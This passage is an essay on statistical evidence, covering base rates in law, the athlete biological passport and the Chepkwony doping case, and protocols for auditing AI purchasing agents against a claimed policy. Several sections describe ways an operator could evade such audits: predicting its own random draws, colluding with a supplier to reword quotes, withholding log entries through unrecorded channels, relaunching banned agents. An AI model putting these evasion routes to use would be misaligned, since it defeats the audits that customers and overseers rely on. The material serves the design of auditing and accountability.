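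In *Just Probabilities*, Lee-Stronach (2023) combines Thomson's causal analysis with formal methods of causal inference. He concludes that standards of proof reduce to probabilities, but working out those probabilities takes more than statistics.

Another probabilist proposal is to judge evidence by its likelihood ratio instead of the final probability. The rodeo organisers could produce the same attendance figures against a spectator who had paid, so some scholars give the figures a ratio of 1, which means they carry no weight. Christian Dahlman replies that the ratio can be well above 1. Suppose the organisers had thought it equally likely that 10 or 501 of the 1,000 spectators would not pay. Learning that the number was 501 is then nearly three times as probable if a given spectator did not pay as if he did. The court can therefore learn something about him from the figures, but only by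 learning how many people in the crowd did not pay.

The likelihood ratio distinguishes the two accusations most clearly. The 95% figure for the agent without a log is a base rate, and nobody has compared that agent's conduct with its claimed policy. The figure for the other agent started at a base rate of 1% and rose to 91% on the evidence of its own orders.

One objection to using base rates to justify blame is that they can expose an honest agent to a higher risk of false accusation because of what other agents did. If an accusation requires odds of 10 to 1 that the agent deviated, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 90 in a group where one in ten agents deviates, but 9,990 in a group where one in 1,000 does. An honest agent's risk of false accusation is therefore up to one in 90 in the first group, compared with up to one in 9,990 in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy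 describes the same objection to priors based on demographic groups, which expose innocent members of some groups to a higher risk of conviction.

An auditor could respond by using base rates to decide which agents to test, but requiring the same likelihood ratio for every public accusation. Raising the required ratio from 90 to 9,990 would take about 290 more orders on average from a 5% agent. When logs are short, she would have to leave some probable deviators unaccused, which anyone who agrees with Enoch and colleagues about the value of accuracy will find hard to accept.

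### When the accused is software

Smith thinks that merely believing Joe is a thief on the basis of statistics does him an injustice, even if he never finds out. An AI agent seems unable to suffer that injustice unless AI systems have interests of their own. A customer can also suspend an agent temporarily without expressing a belief that it deviated. Enoch and colleagues note that a shop's poor record is a good enough reason to avoid its sandwiches, and that people often accept statistics as a basis for precautions. Likewise, a customer can switch off an agent that is 95% likely to be steering the customer's orders. Thomson's principle also supports this, since a speaker needs less of a guarantee when others stand to lose less. The customer probably shouldn't need individual evidence for a suspension that can be reversed and that claims nothing about this particular agent.

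A public accusation is different because people will blame whoever is behind the agent. The operator that edited 95 of its 100 agents has little reason to complain if it is blamed. It resembles Tice, in another of Thomson's examples, who fires 95 pellets at an enemy while somebody else independently fires five. One pellet kills the victim, and nobody can tell who fired it. Tice is guilty of attempted murder either way, but Thomson expects readers to be uncomfortable convicting him of murder on a 95% chance. Similarly, the auditor can accuse the operator of editing 95 agents, which she can prove, without telling any particular customer that its agent was one of them.

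If 100 separate firms had each configured an agent, and 95 had chosen to take commissions, the other five would be innocent. Accusing any one firm because of the group figure alone would be as objectionable as suing a random spectator at the rodeo.

Even a log that proves an operator deviated from its policy may not show which orders were affected. Suppose an auditor shows that the operator raised X's share from 2% to 5% by sending some orders straight to X, and a customer wants a refund for an order that went to X on Tuesday. The claimed policy would have sent some of these orders to X anyway, so the chance that the operator diverted this one is only about 61%, almost the same as the chance that the taxi belonged to Red Cab. The operator could still compensate the customer without identifying the diverted orders. If 50 of the customer's 1,000 orders went to X, the operator diverted about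 31 of them on average and could refund the overcharge on 31 orders. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a California court similarly used drug companies' market shares to assign liability when a woman could not tell which company had made the drug that harmed her.

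## What does the athlete biological passport show about statistical accusations?

Since 2009, anti-doping authorities have been able to accuse a named athlete using statistics about the athlete's blood, without finding a banned substance in it. They use the *athlete biological passport*, a record of the athlete's test results over several years. Krumm, Botrè and colleagues (2022), in *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport*, count more than 180 rule violations since the passport began. Sottas, Robinson and colleagues, in *The Athlete Biological Passport*, explain that it is needed because many doping substances are now identical to ones the body makes, so their effects can be easier to detect than the substances themselves.

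The blood part of the passport relies mainly on two measurements. Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, and reticulocytes are red cells that have only just left the bone marrow. The hormone erythropoietin (EPO) makes the body produce more red cells. When an athlete stops injecting it, haemoglobin stays high for a while but the body cuts production, so the share of reticulocytes falls. The *OFF-score* combines the two:

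OFF-score = haemoglobin in grams per litre − 60 × √(reticulocyte percentage).

With haemoglobin at 150 and reticulocytes at 1%, the score is 90. If reticulocytes fall to 0.25%, the score rises to 120. Other parts of the passport cover steroids and growth hormone, according to the International Testing Agency's guide *The Athlete Biological Passport (ABP)*.

### Limits that adapt to one athlete

Sports federations used to apply the same limits to everyone, such as a maximum of 50% red cells by volume for men. *Athlete biological passport* (Dragčević, Pandžić Jakšić and Jakšić, 2024) describes two problems with this: about 10% of elite male rowers naturally exceed 51%, and an athlete with a low natural level can dope up to the limit.

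The passport's *adaptive model*, which Sottas and colleagues developed, starts with limits for a whole population and moves them towards the athlete's own values as samples come in. A simplified version shows how. Suppose that clean male cyclists have an average haemoglobin of 142 g/L, that their personal averages differ with a standard deviation of 8, and that each man's readings vary around his own average with a standard deviation of 6. (These figures roughly match ten elite cyclists whom Astolfi, Crettaz von Roten and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables*, followed for a year.) After *n* readings, Bayes' rule gives the athlete's own average a weight of

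*w* = 64/(64 + 36/*n*),

and gives the population average the rest. The next reading should then have a standard deviation of √(36 + 64(1 − *w*)), and 99% of clean readings should fall within 2.58 standard deviations of the weighted average. For a cyclist whose readings average 134, the limits move as follows:

| Earlier readings | Lower limit (g/L) | Upper limit (g/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 116 | 168 |
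| 1 | 117 | 157 |
| 4 | 118 | 152 |
| 9 | 118 | 151 |

After four samples, a reading of 155 is abnormal for this athlete, though it would be normal for a new one. The limits soon stop narrowing because his blood itself varies from month to month.

According to Dragčević and colleagues, the real model sets its starting limits by sex, age, ethnic origin, type of sport and altitude. It also treats each marker separately, although the markers are related. *Bayesian Computation of Copula-based Multivariate Models with an Application to Doping Detection* (Masillo, 2026) tests two ways of modelling the markers jointly on elite athletes' passports, and the two classified the athletes consistently.

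Published accounts often give the limits as 99% for a single value and 99.9% for a sequence. Both figures appear in the *Athlete Biological Passport Operating Guidelines* (2021) of the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), where a sequence means up to the last five valid values of a marker. WADA's *International Standard for Results Management* (2025), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, keeps the 99% limit for single values but gives no figure for sequences. Under the new standard, an odd sequence will no longer trigger an expert review automatically, and the unit that manages the passport will decide whether to ask for one.

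Limits set at 99% produce many false alarms. A clean athlete who gives 17 samples has about a 16% chance that at least one haemoglobin value falls outside the limits, even if the model is perfect. Authorities collect more than 30,000 blood samples a year, so they should expect about 300 such values each year from clean blood alone.

### From an unusual reading to a ban

An abnormal value therefore only starts an inquiry. Under the 2027 standard, it goes as follows:

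1. The software reports an *atypical passport finding* when a primary marker falls outside the athlete's limits.
2. An expert who does not know the athlete's name rates the passport "normal", "suspicious", "likely doping" or "likely medical condition". A rating of "suspicious" leads to more tests.
3. If the rating is "likely doping", two more experts review the same data without seeing the first opinion. The case continues only if all three agree.
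4. The three experts study the laboratory documents and write a joint report. If they still agree, the management unit declares an *adverse passport finding*, and the athlete receives the report and a chance to explain.
5. The experts consider the explanation. If they remain unanimous, the authority charges the athlete and suspends him or her provisionally.
6. A tribunal hears the case. The authority has to prove doping to the tribunal's "comfortable satisfaction", a standard between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

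The experts are not allowed to pool opinions they formed at different times on different data. This prevents an authority from asking again after each new sample until it has three votes.

Two other rules are less reassuring. WADA rightly tells experts to base their opinion on the relative likelihood of doping and of a normal or medical cause, but it adds that they need not settle on a particular doping scenario, because doping "is not always logical". Without a scenario, or a set of scenarios with weights fixed in advance, nobody can calculate how probable a given profile would be if the athlete had doped, and an expert can find a doping explanation for almost any odd reading. The standard also bars the experts' initial comments from legal proceedings under all circumstances, so an athlete will never learn whether one of the three had doubts at first.

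### The case of Hillary Chepkwony

In May 2026, a tribunal banned the Kenyan distance runner Hillary Chepkwony for four years. The World Athletics Disciplinary Tribunal's *Decision of the Disciplinary Tribunal* describes 17 blood samples collected between September 2022 and January 2025. Two of them, from 24 and 29 August 2024, were abnormal. Haemoglobin was within his limits in both, but the reticulocyte percentage was too low, and in the second sample the OFF-score was also outside its limits. Three experts thought these results fitted a course of EPO that began in late July or early August and had recently ended, and they called doping "highly likely".

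Chepkwony said he had been ill at the time but did not offer illness as the explanation. He argued instead that the samples were unreliable. The first had spent 50 hours in transport, including 16.5 hours below 2°C, and his expert witness argued that the cold had destroyed reticulocytes. The rules address this risk by requiring a *blood stability score* below 85. The score is three times the average temperature in degrees Celsius plus the number of hours between collection and analysis. This sample scored 64 and never froze, whereas the authority had excluded an earlier sample of his because of sub-zero temperatures.

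He challenged the second sample, which scored 43, with a private blood test from the same day, but the clinic had not measured reticulocytes, the marker in dispute. The tribunal also found that his expert had misdescribed an earlier case, in which the judges had rejected the expert's cold-storage experiment. It accepted both samples and found the violation proven.

The two sides argued almost entirely about the quality of the data. The decision contains no likelihood ratio, false-accusation rate or base rate, and it doesn't discuss how far the two samples count as separate evidence. The samples were transported separately, so an error in handling one would not explain the other. But they were taken only five days apart, and a single illness could have affected both.

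Chepkwony had agreed in July 2025 to stop competing while he prepared his explanation, but his ban started only when he was charged in December. The tribunal called the extra months "completely unfair" and regretted that the rules did not let it backdate the ban. It also noted that World Athletics, the sport's governing body, had given him 14 days to respond and then taken over three months to charge him.

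### How often are the reviewers right?

The best available figures come from a randomised trial. For *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists* (2019), Heuberger, van Eenoo and colleagues gave trained cyclists weekly injections of EPO or a placebo for eight weeks and took seven blood samples from each. Two evaluators from a passport management unit then rated 47 passports without knowing who had received what. Each identified 21 of the 23 cyclists on EPO, a sensitivity of 91.3%. One evaluator cleared all 24 cyclists on placebo, a specificity of 100%, and the other flagged one of them, a specificity of 95.8%.

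These figures count a rating of "suspicious" as a detection, so they measure how well the passport raises suspicion. If only "positive" counts, the two evaluators caught 14 and 15 of the 23, or 61% and 65%, and neither wrongly accused anyone. When used for accusations, the passport therefore misses more than a third of athletes on a regular course of EPO.

In the trial, only one of the two evaluators found the flagged placebo cyclist suspicious, so a rule requiring both to be suspicious would have cleared everyone on placebo and still caught 20 of the 23 cyclists on EPO. But requiring unanimity protects an athlete only against mistakes that reviewers make separately. If an unreported illness distorts the blood values, it could mislead all three experts in the same way.

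With only 24 cyclists on placebo, finding no false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 12%. Heuberger and colleagues did not have access to WADA's software, so they built an approximation with limits of 99.7%. They also did not test the later stages of a case, so the trial provides little evidence about how often the full procedure convicts a clean athlete.

The urine test for EPO does worse, detecting 64% of all samples from cyclists who had taken EPO and none of those taken 13 days or more after the last dose. An authority that refused to use statistical evidence would miss many athletes who stop injecting long enough before a test.

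Results from volunteers may not carry over to athletes who are trying to avoid detection. Hopker, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Discrimination of Urinary Steroid Biomarkers in the Athlete Biological Passport*, combined the passport's steroid ratios into a single score. They measured performance by the *area under the curve*, the probability that a randomly chosen doped case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would give 0.5. Classifiers reached up to 0.97 on volunteers who had taken high doses of testosterone. Classifiers trained on volunteers reached at most 0.67 on real athletes' records. Training on both kinds of data raised this to 0.75.

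At a threshold with a 10% false-positive rate, the combined score identified 37% of sanctioned athletes. Of the 3,905 athletes, 286 had a known violation. The score flagged 528 athletes, and only about one in five of them had a known violation, though some of the others may have doped without getting caught. The score is more useful for its intended purpose, which is to choose samples for an expensive isotope test that detects steroids from outside the body.

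### A rare reading and a probable cause

WADA's standard describes a value outside the 99% range as having a "1:100 chance or less that this result is due to normal physiological variation". But the model calculates how often clean blood would produce such a value. The standard presents this as the probability that normal variation caused the value, which is the prosecutor's fallacy.

The word "Bayesian" adds to the confusion, because the adaptive model uses Bayes' rule to learn an athlete's normal range and never calculates the probability that the athlete doped. Yet the review *Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport* describes the model as a way to determine the probability that variations in an athlete's blood have a prohibited origin.

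Dragčević and colleagues report a scale, credited to a 2008 paper by Sottas and colleagues, on which 99.8% to 99.9% means "practically proved doping" and 95% to 99.09% means "very likely". They present it directly after the 99% limit, without distinguishing how rare a value is among clean athletes from how likely the athlete is to have doped. If 99.8% means that only 0.2% of clean athletes would have so extreme a value, the label "practically proved doping" is wrong. If 5% of athletes doped and a tenth of those had values that extreme, the probability that an athlete with such a value had doped would be about 72%. The labels make more sense if the percentages are probabilities of doping, but calculating those requires a base rate.

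WADA's experts consider other evidence, such as competition dates and laboratory records, before they call doping "likely". This partly answers the base-rate objection. But an expert who concludes that doping is "highly likely" has assumed something about how common it is, and the procedure does not require anyone to state that assumption.

### Altitude, illness and small doses

Haemoglobin is measured as a concentration, so it changes with the amount of water in the blood as well as with the number of red cells. Hard training dilutes it, and altitude raises it. Dragčević and colleagues cite an analysis in which the rise from altitude levelled off at 9.4 g/L after an exposure equivalent to about 17 days at 2,500 metres. For the cyclist in the table with nine earlier readings, a rise of that size would increase his chance of exceeding the upper limit from 0.5% to about 14%. An authority that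 did not know he had trained at altitude would be using the wrong null hypothesis.

Athletes therefore report altitude exposure and recent medical procedures when they give blood. Some evidence also suggests that ordinary life rarely produces atypical results. Astolfi and colleagues sampled ten cyclists monthly for a year and found no value outside any cyclist's personal limits, although one cyclist spent 27 days at high altitude in Peru and another slept in a low-oxygen tent for 36 nights. *Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport* calls the approach "rather robust". But Krumm and colleagues also found atypical profiles in studies of natural influences, though less often than in studies of doping.

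Rare medical conditions are harder to deal with. *Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence* describes an athlete whose haemoglobin was outside his personal limits in two of 43 valid samples, one of them taken after a legal blood donation. The report suggests that a genetic variant of uncertain significance may explain the results, and stresses that none of his values were abnormal for the general population. The point about population values is weak because personal limits exist to catch changes that population limits miss. The number of samples is a better argument, because a clean athlete has a 35% chance of at least one haemoglobin value outside the limits in 43 samples.

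Athletes can also take doses too small to push any value past the limits. Krumm and colleagues acknowledge that the passport is less sensitive to such *micro-dosing*, but say it may still have reduced how much athletes dare to take. Narrower limits would catch more micro-dosers, but would also flag more clean athletes who had been at altitude.

### What an auditor of AI agents can borrow

An auditor with many purchasing agents could set limits in the same way. A new agent's limits would at first be based on comparable agents, then increasingly on its own orders. This would allow for customers' different needs, since one office may have good reason to buy from supplier X far more often than another.

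However, the passport compares athletes with their own earlier results, and an agent's earlier behavior may not match its claimed policy. If the operator has sent 5% of orders to X since the first day, 5% will look normal for that agent, even though the operator claims 2%. Similarly, an athlete who doped before the first sample and never stopped has a misleading baseline. An agent whose rate rises from 1% to 2% after an update has departed from its past but moved closer to its claim.

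The separation between a flag and a charge is easier to apply to AI agents. The auditor could have reviewers examine a flagged log without knowing the operator's name, and require them to reach the same conclusion from the same data. The operator should then see the evidence and have time to answer it, because the operator may know about a discount or a software fault that the log does not show. Chepkwony's case suggests that both sides should also face similar deadlines, and that any period in which the operator withdraws the agent should count towards a later suspension.

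WADA's treatment of acquitted athletes is also worth copying. They receive a new passport, and experts see the old data only if they unanimously find "likely doping" in the new one. An auditor who clears an agent could likewise start a new test, so that old suspicions do not affect how she interprets new orders.

An athlete's blood changes over weeks, but an operator can replace an agent's model overnight and make its baseline obsolete. The operator can also relaunch a banned agent under another name, so the auditor's verdict has to apply to both the specific configuration and its operator.

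However, if the operator has preserved the claimed version of the agent, the auditor can give it the same orders thousands of times and count how often it buys at least as much from X as the log shows. She can then report a measured false-accusation rate. The passport's experts can only write "highly likely", because nobody can repeat the same month of an athlete's life with and without EPO.

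## What can an accountable system guarantee when agents are random?

PeerReview, an accountability system that checks networked computers by replay, guarantees that it never exposes an honest participant as faulty. That guarantee depends on every participant being deterministic, so an auditor of agents that sample their actions has to restore determinism or accept a weaker guarantee, like that of anti-doping panels, which will occasionally ban a clean athlete.

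### How PeerReview works

Haeberlen and colleagues designed PeerReview for networks whose members don't all trust one another. Each computer, or *node*, runs a known program and signs its messages with its own key. The system works as follows:

1. Each node keeps a log of everything it receives and sends. Every entry includes a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from that entry and the previous hash, so changing an old entry would change all the later hashes.
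2. When a node sends or acknowledges a message, it includes its latest hash, signed. This commits it to everything in its log so far.
3. The other nodes forward these signed hashes to the node's *witnesses*, a group of nodes that check it. If a node shows different logs to different partners, its signed hashes will not fit into a single log, which proves that it cheated.
4. The witnesses regularly fetch the log and replay it on a correct copy of the program. A mismatch exposes the node, and anyone can check the signed log.
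5. If a node does not answer a request or acknowledge a message, the others suspect it until it does.

For a purchasing agent, the signatures would also help with the false price lists mentioned earlier, which a test of the agent's choices cannot detect. In PeerReview, a log entry for a received message must include the sender's signature, so the operator cannot invent a competitor's quote. But PeerReview cannot check facts that come from outside the network. Haeberlen and colleagues describe a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale.

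### Accuracy and completeness

PeerReview's two guarantees use two technical terms. A node is *detectably faulty* if it breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct node, directly or through other nodes. It is *detectably ignorant* if it never acknowledges a message from a correct node.

- *Completeness:* Every correct node eventually suspects every detectably ignorant node forever. If a node is detectably faulty, every correct node eventually exposes, or forever suspects, that node or a faulty accomplice that passed on the effects of its bad message.
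- *Accuracy:* No correct node forever suspects another correct node, and no correct node ever exposes another correct node.

The technical report by Haeberlen and colleagues proves by contradiction that a correct node cannot expose an honest one. If it did, it would hold one of two kinds of proof. The first is a pair of signed records that cannot belong to the same log, but an honest node keeps only one log. The second is a signed log that fails the replay. An honest node records its inputs and outputs faithfully, and *because its program is deterministic*, replaying the same inputs must give the same outputs, so its log cannot fail.

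The second half of the argument fails for an agent that samples. If an honest purchasing agent and the auditor's copy each independently choose X for 2% of orders, they disagree about whether to choose X on 3.9% of orders. PeerReview would then have about a 98% chance of exposing the honest agent within 100 orders.

The first half still holds, because it does not depend on how the agent chooses. An operator who deletes entries, rewrites them or keeps two logs can be caught without statistics.

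Even for deterministic programs, the proof of accuracy assumes that messages eventually arrive, because an honest node clears itself by answering a challenge. Xiao and Xiao (2010), in *PeerReview analysis and re-evaluation for accountability in distributed systems or networks*, found that PeerReview can maintain neither of its guarantees if the network may lose a message permanently.

PeerReview has a probabilistic version that relaxes only completeness, the guarantee that faulty nodes are detected. Guaranteed detection needs at least one correct witness for every faulty node, so if up to 100 of 1,000 nodes may be faulty, each node needs 100 witnesses. If the designers accept a one in 100,000 chance that some node has only faulty witnesses, eight witnesses per node are enough, since 1,000 × 0.1^8 = 0.00001. They can reduce traffic further by forwarding only a random sample of the signed hashes,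 if they accept missing, say, 1% of offences. Checking less lets more faulty nodes escape detection, but it never creates a proof against an honest node.

### Making random choices checkable

Replay would work again if the auditor's copy used the same random numbers as the agent. Publishing the *seed*, the starting value from which a program calculates its random numbers, would make this possible, but it would also let everyone predict the agent's future choices. A supplier could then raise its price just before an order it was certain to win. If the operator could pick a new seed after each audit, it could try many and keep one that favoured X.

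Backes, Druschel and colleagues (2009), in *CSAR*, solved this problem with random numbers that anyone can check afterwards but outsiders cannot predict:

1. The node publishes a large number *n*, the product of two primes that it keeps secret. Anyone can cube a number and take the remainder after dividing by *n*. Reversing this, which amounts to taking a cube root, is believed to be infeasible without the primes.
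2. The node and its witnesses choose the first value together. Each commits to a random number before seeing the others', and they combine the numbers. If at least one participant is honest, nobody controls the result.
3. The node calculates each new value as the cube root of the previous one. It hashes the new value to get the random number it will use.
4. The node records the value in its log. An auditor cubes it to check that it leads back to the previous value, and hashes it to check the random number.

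With a tiny modulus of 55 = 5 × 11 and a first value of 2, the next value is 18, because 18³ = 5,832 leaves a remainder of 2. After that comes 17, because 17³ = 4,913 leaves a remainder of 18. (The real protocol also hashes the chain at intervals, and the node has to show that every number has only one cube root, since otherwise it could choose between them.)

Backes and colleagues tested the method on a web server that charged its users by picking stored files at random. Users wanted proof that the picks were fair, but anyone who could predict them could have removed a file just before it was picked. Making the randomness checkable increased the size of the server's log by 0.3% and the amount of data sent to auditors by 4.2%.

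Suppose the purchasing agent draws a number between 0 and 1 for each order and chooses X if it is below 0.02. If the log records an order to X with a draw of 0.61, that single order proves a deviation. An operator who raises X's share to 5% leaves such a mismatch in 3% of orders, so the first appears after about 33 orders on average, whereas a statistical test needs at least 390. The draws also show which orders the operator diverted, so a customer seeking a refund for Tuesday's order no longer has to rely on a 61% probability.

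An operator can still cheat by predicting its own draws, as Backes and colleagues acknowledge. About one draw in 50 selects X, and the operator could save those draws for the most expensive orders. X would still get 2% of orders, and every draw would pass the check. Making each draw depend on incoming messages does not help if two dishonest parties cooperate, because X could reword its quote until the draw selected it. A new joint coin toss for every order would prevent this but require more communication. A remedy that needs less communication is for the customer to number its orders and require order *k* to use draw *k*.

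### What a language model would need

The random numbers would be the easy part. On the hardware of 2009, the CSAR method took 19 microseconds to generate a number and about 6 to check one, so a reply of 1,000 tokens would need about 19 milliseconds. (Those tests used a 1,024-bit key, which is now considered too short.)

Everything else that affects the output has to be fixed too. In *HANSARD*, a proposed design for investigating harm by groups of agents, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) call the necessary record a *determinism capsule*. It contains the seed, the sampling settings, hashes that identify the model version, and every response from the agent's tools. They note that closed-model services may change versions without notice, which may make any replay uninformative.

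The arithmetic must also be repeatable. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) gets identical outputs from open models only by running replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server. Processing several requests together brings back the rounding differences described earlier, even in serving modes meant to prevent them. Commercial services normally process many requests together because it is cheaper.

Checkable draws make small rounding errors less of a problem. If the operator's system gives X a probability of 0.0200 and the auditor's copy gives 0.0203, the two disagree only when the draw falls between those values, which happens in three orders out of 10,000. Rounding cannot explain why an agent chose X on a draw of 0.61. For longer text, the auditor should give her copy the logged text up to each token and check only the next one, so that an early difference does not affect later tokens. She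 can then expose the agent only when a draw misses by more than rounding could plausibly explain.

Finally, someone other than the operator must be able to run the model. Backes and colleagues list this among the limits of their method because auditors learn the node's internal state. They considered cryptographic proofs that would hide that state, but judged them far too slow for most uses. An operator with a proprietary model may therefore have to give it to an auditor both sides trust.

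### Accuracy with a stated error rate

If the agent's random numbers cannot be checked, any finite log of permitted actions could have arisen by chance under the claimed policy, so accuracy has to be a probabilistic guarantee. The following definitions combine PeerReview's guarantees with the error rates of a statistical test. None of the works discussed here states them in this form.

- *Probabilistic accuracy:* The probability that an agent following its claimed policy is *ever* exposed is at most α.
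- *Probabilistic completeness:* If an agent's policy diverges from its claimed policy by at least δ per action, on average, over *n* audited actions, the probability that it is exposed is at least 1 − β.

If an auditor bets against the claimed policy, as described earlier, and exposes the agent when her wealth reaches 1,000, she meets the first definition with an α of 0.1%. If she bets on a rate of 5% and the agent chooses X at least that often, she has about a 95% chance of exposing it within about 1,000 orders.

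This does not yet satisfy the second definition, because the bet covers deviations in only one direction. The auditor's bet will never expose an agent that has secretly stopped choosing X, even though that agent's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the claimed policy is 0.0202 per order, more than the 0.0163 of an agent that chooses X 5% of the time. She could expose that agent after 377 orders by putting half her money on a rate of 0%. Otherwise, she should say that her guarantee covers only deviations that favour X.

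The choice of measure for δ also matters. An agent that uses a forbidden supplier once in a million orders has infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence from its claimed policy, but it will probably not use that supplier in the next 1,000 orders. If the guarantee must cover rare actions, the squared Hellinger distance is a better measure, because it stays small when the forbidden action is rare.

### Why "ever" matters

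The word "ever" costs PeerReview nothing. If one replay cannot expose an honest node, a million replays cannot either. Statistical risks accumulate. Suppose the auditor tests an agent every week on new orders with an α of 0.001. Over ten years she runs 520 tests, and if they are independent, the probability that she accuses an honest agent at least once is

1 − 0.999^520 ≈ 41%.

Each weekly report could truthfully give a false-accusation rate of 0.1%. To keep the ten-year rate at 0.1%, she could use an α of about one in 520,000 for each test, but that bound would hold only for those ten years. She could instead carry her wealth from week to week as a single e-process, so that one wealth limit of 1,000 applies for as long as the agent runs.

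The auditor also has to decide whether her limit on false accusations applies to each claimed policy separately or to all of an operator's claims together. An operator who releases a new version every month will make 120 claims in ten years. If the auditor starts a new test with an α of 0.001 for each claim, an honest operator has about an 11% chance of being falsely accused at least once. She can keep the total chance to at most 0.001 by carrying her betting wealth over from one version to the next and always betting against whichever policy the operator claims at the time.

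### Several auditors and selected segments

In PeerReview, one correct witness is enough to catch a faulty node, and a dishonest witness cannot frame an honest node because everyone else can check the proof. Adding witnesses can therefore improve detection without risking false accusations. When auditors use statistical tests instead, each additional auditor raises the chance that an honest agent is accused. If eight auditors each test an honest agent on different orders with an α of 0.001, the probability that at least one accuses it is about 0.8%.

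The auditors can avoid this by sharing one unit of imaginary money. If ten of them start with a tenth of a unit each and expose the agent only when their combined wealth reaches 1,000 units, the lifetime rate is still at most 0.1%. The bound holds even if they all read the same log. If only one auditor bets on the right rival, exposing the agent takes about 140 more orders, on average, than if she had started with the whole unit.

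An auditor can safely choose which part of a deterministic program's log to show, because any mismatch proves a deviation, however it was found. With a random agent, that choice can make an ordinary record look like evidence of deviation. An honest agent has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending eight or more of a given 100 orders to X. But an auditor who divides 10,000 of its orders into 100 segments and picks the worst has about a 9% chance of finding a segment like that.

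An operator can also selectively withhold entries that look bad. Signed hashes expose changes to entries already in the log, but not an order that was never logged. In the system Sardianos and colleagues describe, separate recording programs outside the agents' control number every entry on each channel. A gap in the numbers reveals a missing entry, but actions taken through an unrecorded channel leave no gap.

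### Evidence that others can recompute

A PeerReview proof convinces third parties because they can run the replay themselves. A statistical accusation can come close to this if the auditor publishes:

1. the complete signed log from the first order of the test, including the orders that counted in the agent's favour;
2. the reference policy, with the software and settings needed to run it;
3. her betting rule and her limit, with proof that she fixed both before the first order;
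4. a register of all the other tests of the same agent, with each test's share of the permitted error.

Anyone can then recalculate her wealth order by order. The register is necessary because a dishonest auditor could otherwise secretly commit to 1,000 betting rules and publish only the luckiest. If she knew an honest agent's next random number, she could also frame it by betting on X only when the agent would choose X. Unpredictable random numbers therefore protect the agent as well as its customers.

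Some evidence can convince the person who gathered it but not others. *AUC* (Graf, Küsters and Rausch, 2022), a framework for proving that protocols are accountable, distinguishes *public judges*, who use only public information, from *local judges*, who also use their own. A voter can tell that her ballot is missing from the public list, but others have to take her word that she cast it. Similarly, an auditor who tests an agent with disguised orders may convince herself but not others, unless the agent's replies are signed. The framework also allows a designated auditor to privately examine evidence that cannot be published.

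### Should statistics expose an agent or only put it under suspicion?

PeerReview's definitions allow a system in which statistical evidence leads only to suspicion. Suppose the auditor bets on the 5% rival and suspects an agent for as long as her wealth is at least 20. At most 5% of honest agents ever come under suspicion. The evidence against an honest agent tends to shrink, so every suspicion of it ends with probability 1, provided the orders keep coming. If an agent chooses X more than about 3.3% of the time, the evidence against it tends to grow, and with probability 1 she eventually suspects it forever.

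PeerReview's completeness guarantee holds if a faulty node is suspected forever, so this rule satisfies both of PeerReview's guarantees with probability 1 for steady deviations above 3.3%. However, nobody can tell at any given moment whether a suspicion will last.

PeerReview has the same difficulty with nodes that do not answer, but an honest node can clear itself by answering, while an honest agent under statistical suspicion can only keep making choices. PeerReview also lets correct nodes stop dealing with a suspected node until it complies. If customers stopped dealing with a suspected purchasing agent, it would receive no new orders, and the auditor would have to send it test orders to give it a chance to clear itself.

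A statistical test should therefore normally lead to suspicion. Exposure in PeerReview is permanent because the proof remains valid even after the node deletes its old logs, but a likelihood ratio can stop being valid evidence if the reference policy turns out to be wrong. The auditor can reserve exposure for altered logs, forbidden actions and draws that do not match. If she also exposes agents when her wealth passes a lifetime limit, she should publish α with the verdict and withdraw the verdict if the reference policy is found to be faulty.

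Sardianos and colleagues would require more evidence before anyone names the person or company responsible. Their strongest category of evidence requires a replay showing that the harm depended on the suspected action, confirmed by independent recorders in different organisations. Using several recorders protects against a single faulty or dishonest one, but not against a faulty reference that the organisations share.

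### Judges who must be fair

Cryptographers have a more general definition of accountability. *Accountability* (Küsters, Truderung and Vogt, 2010) analyses protocols for contract signing, voting and auctions. As *Programs as Actual Causes* (2015) describes the definition, a protocol's designers list rules for who may be blamed if something goes wrong, and a *judge* examines what happened and gives a verdict. The judge must be *fair*, never blaming an honest party, and *complete*, blaming somebody whenever the rules require it.

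The two requirements differ in strictness. A false verdict may occur only with *negligible* probability, which shrinks extremely fast as the cryptographic keys get longer. The probability of missing a violation can be larger, as long as the designers state it. *Formal Analysis of Chaumian Mix Nets with Randomized Partial Checking* studies an example in which servers shuffle encrypted votes to hide who cast them. Checking only a random part of each server's work takes less computation, but a server that alters a vote may escape detection. As in PeerReview's probabilistic version, the reduced checking weakens completeness.

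A statistical test with an α of 0.1% is not fair in this sense, but a longer log could in principle make it fair. Requiring a likelihood ratio of 2^128 would make a false accusation about as unlikely as guessing a 128-bit key on the first try. An agent that chooses X 5% of the time would reach that ratio after about 5,450 orders. But long before then, an error in the reference policy would be a far more likely explanation for the mismatch than chance.

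In the framework of Graf and colleagues, an auditor who cannot tell which party misbehaved can still give the verdict that at least one member of a group did. If the operator rents its model from another company, the auditor may be able to tell from the log that the actual policy differs from the claimed one, but not which company changed it. The fair verdict is then that the operator or the model's host misbehaved. That verdict would be unfair if both had been honest and the auditor's reference was wrong.

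### Exact and statistical replay in Audita

Du and Chen's system, Audita, comes closest to combining a strict guarantee with a statistical one. It investigates which agents in a group caused a harmful outcome. The agents sign their messages, and each message cites the earlier ones it responds to. To test a suspected message, the system replays the incident without it and reports it as a cause only if the risk of harm falls by at least a chosen margin.

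If the replay is exact, a false report is impossible under the system's assumptions. Otherwise, Audita replays the incident *n* times with the message and *n* times without it. It reports a cause only if the observed fall in risk exceeds the margin by at least

2 × √(ln(4/α) / 2*n*).

*Hoeffding's inequality*, which bounds how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true probability, then limits the chance of a false report to at most α. The test needs a lot of data when the effect is small. With an α of 0.001 and 1,000 replays of each kind, the observed fall has to exceed the margin by about 13 percentage points. Even with a margin of zero, a fall from 5% to 2% would take about 18,400 replays of each kind. The bound applies to each reported cause separately, so the risk of at least one false report grows over many incidents, as it does with weekly audits.

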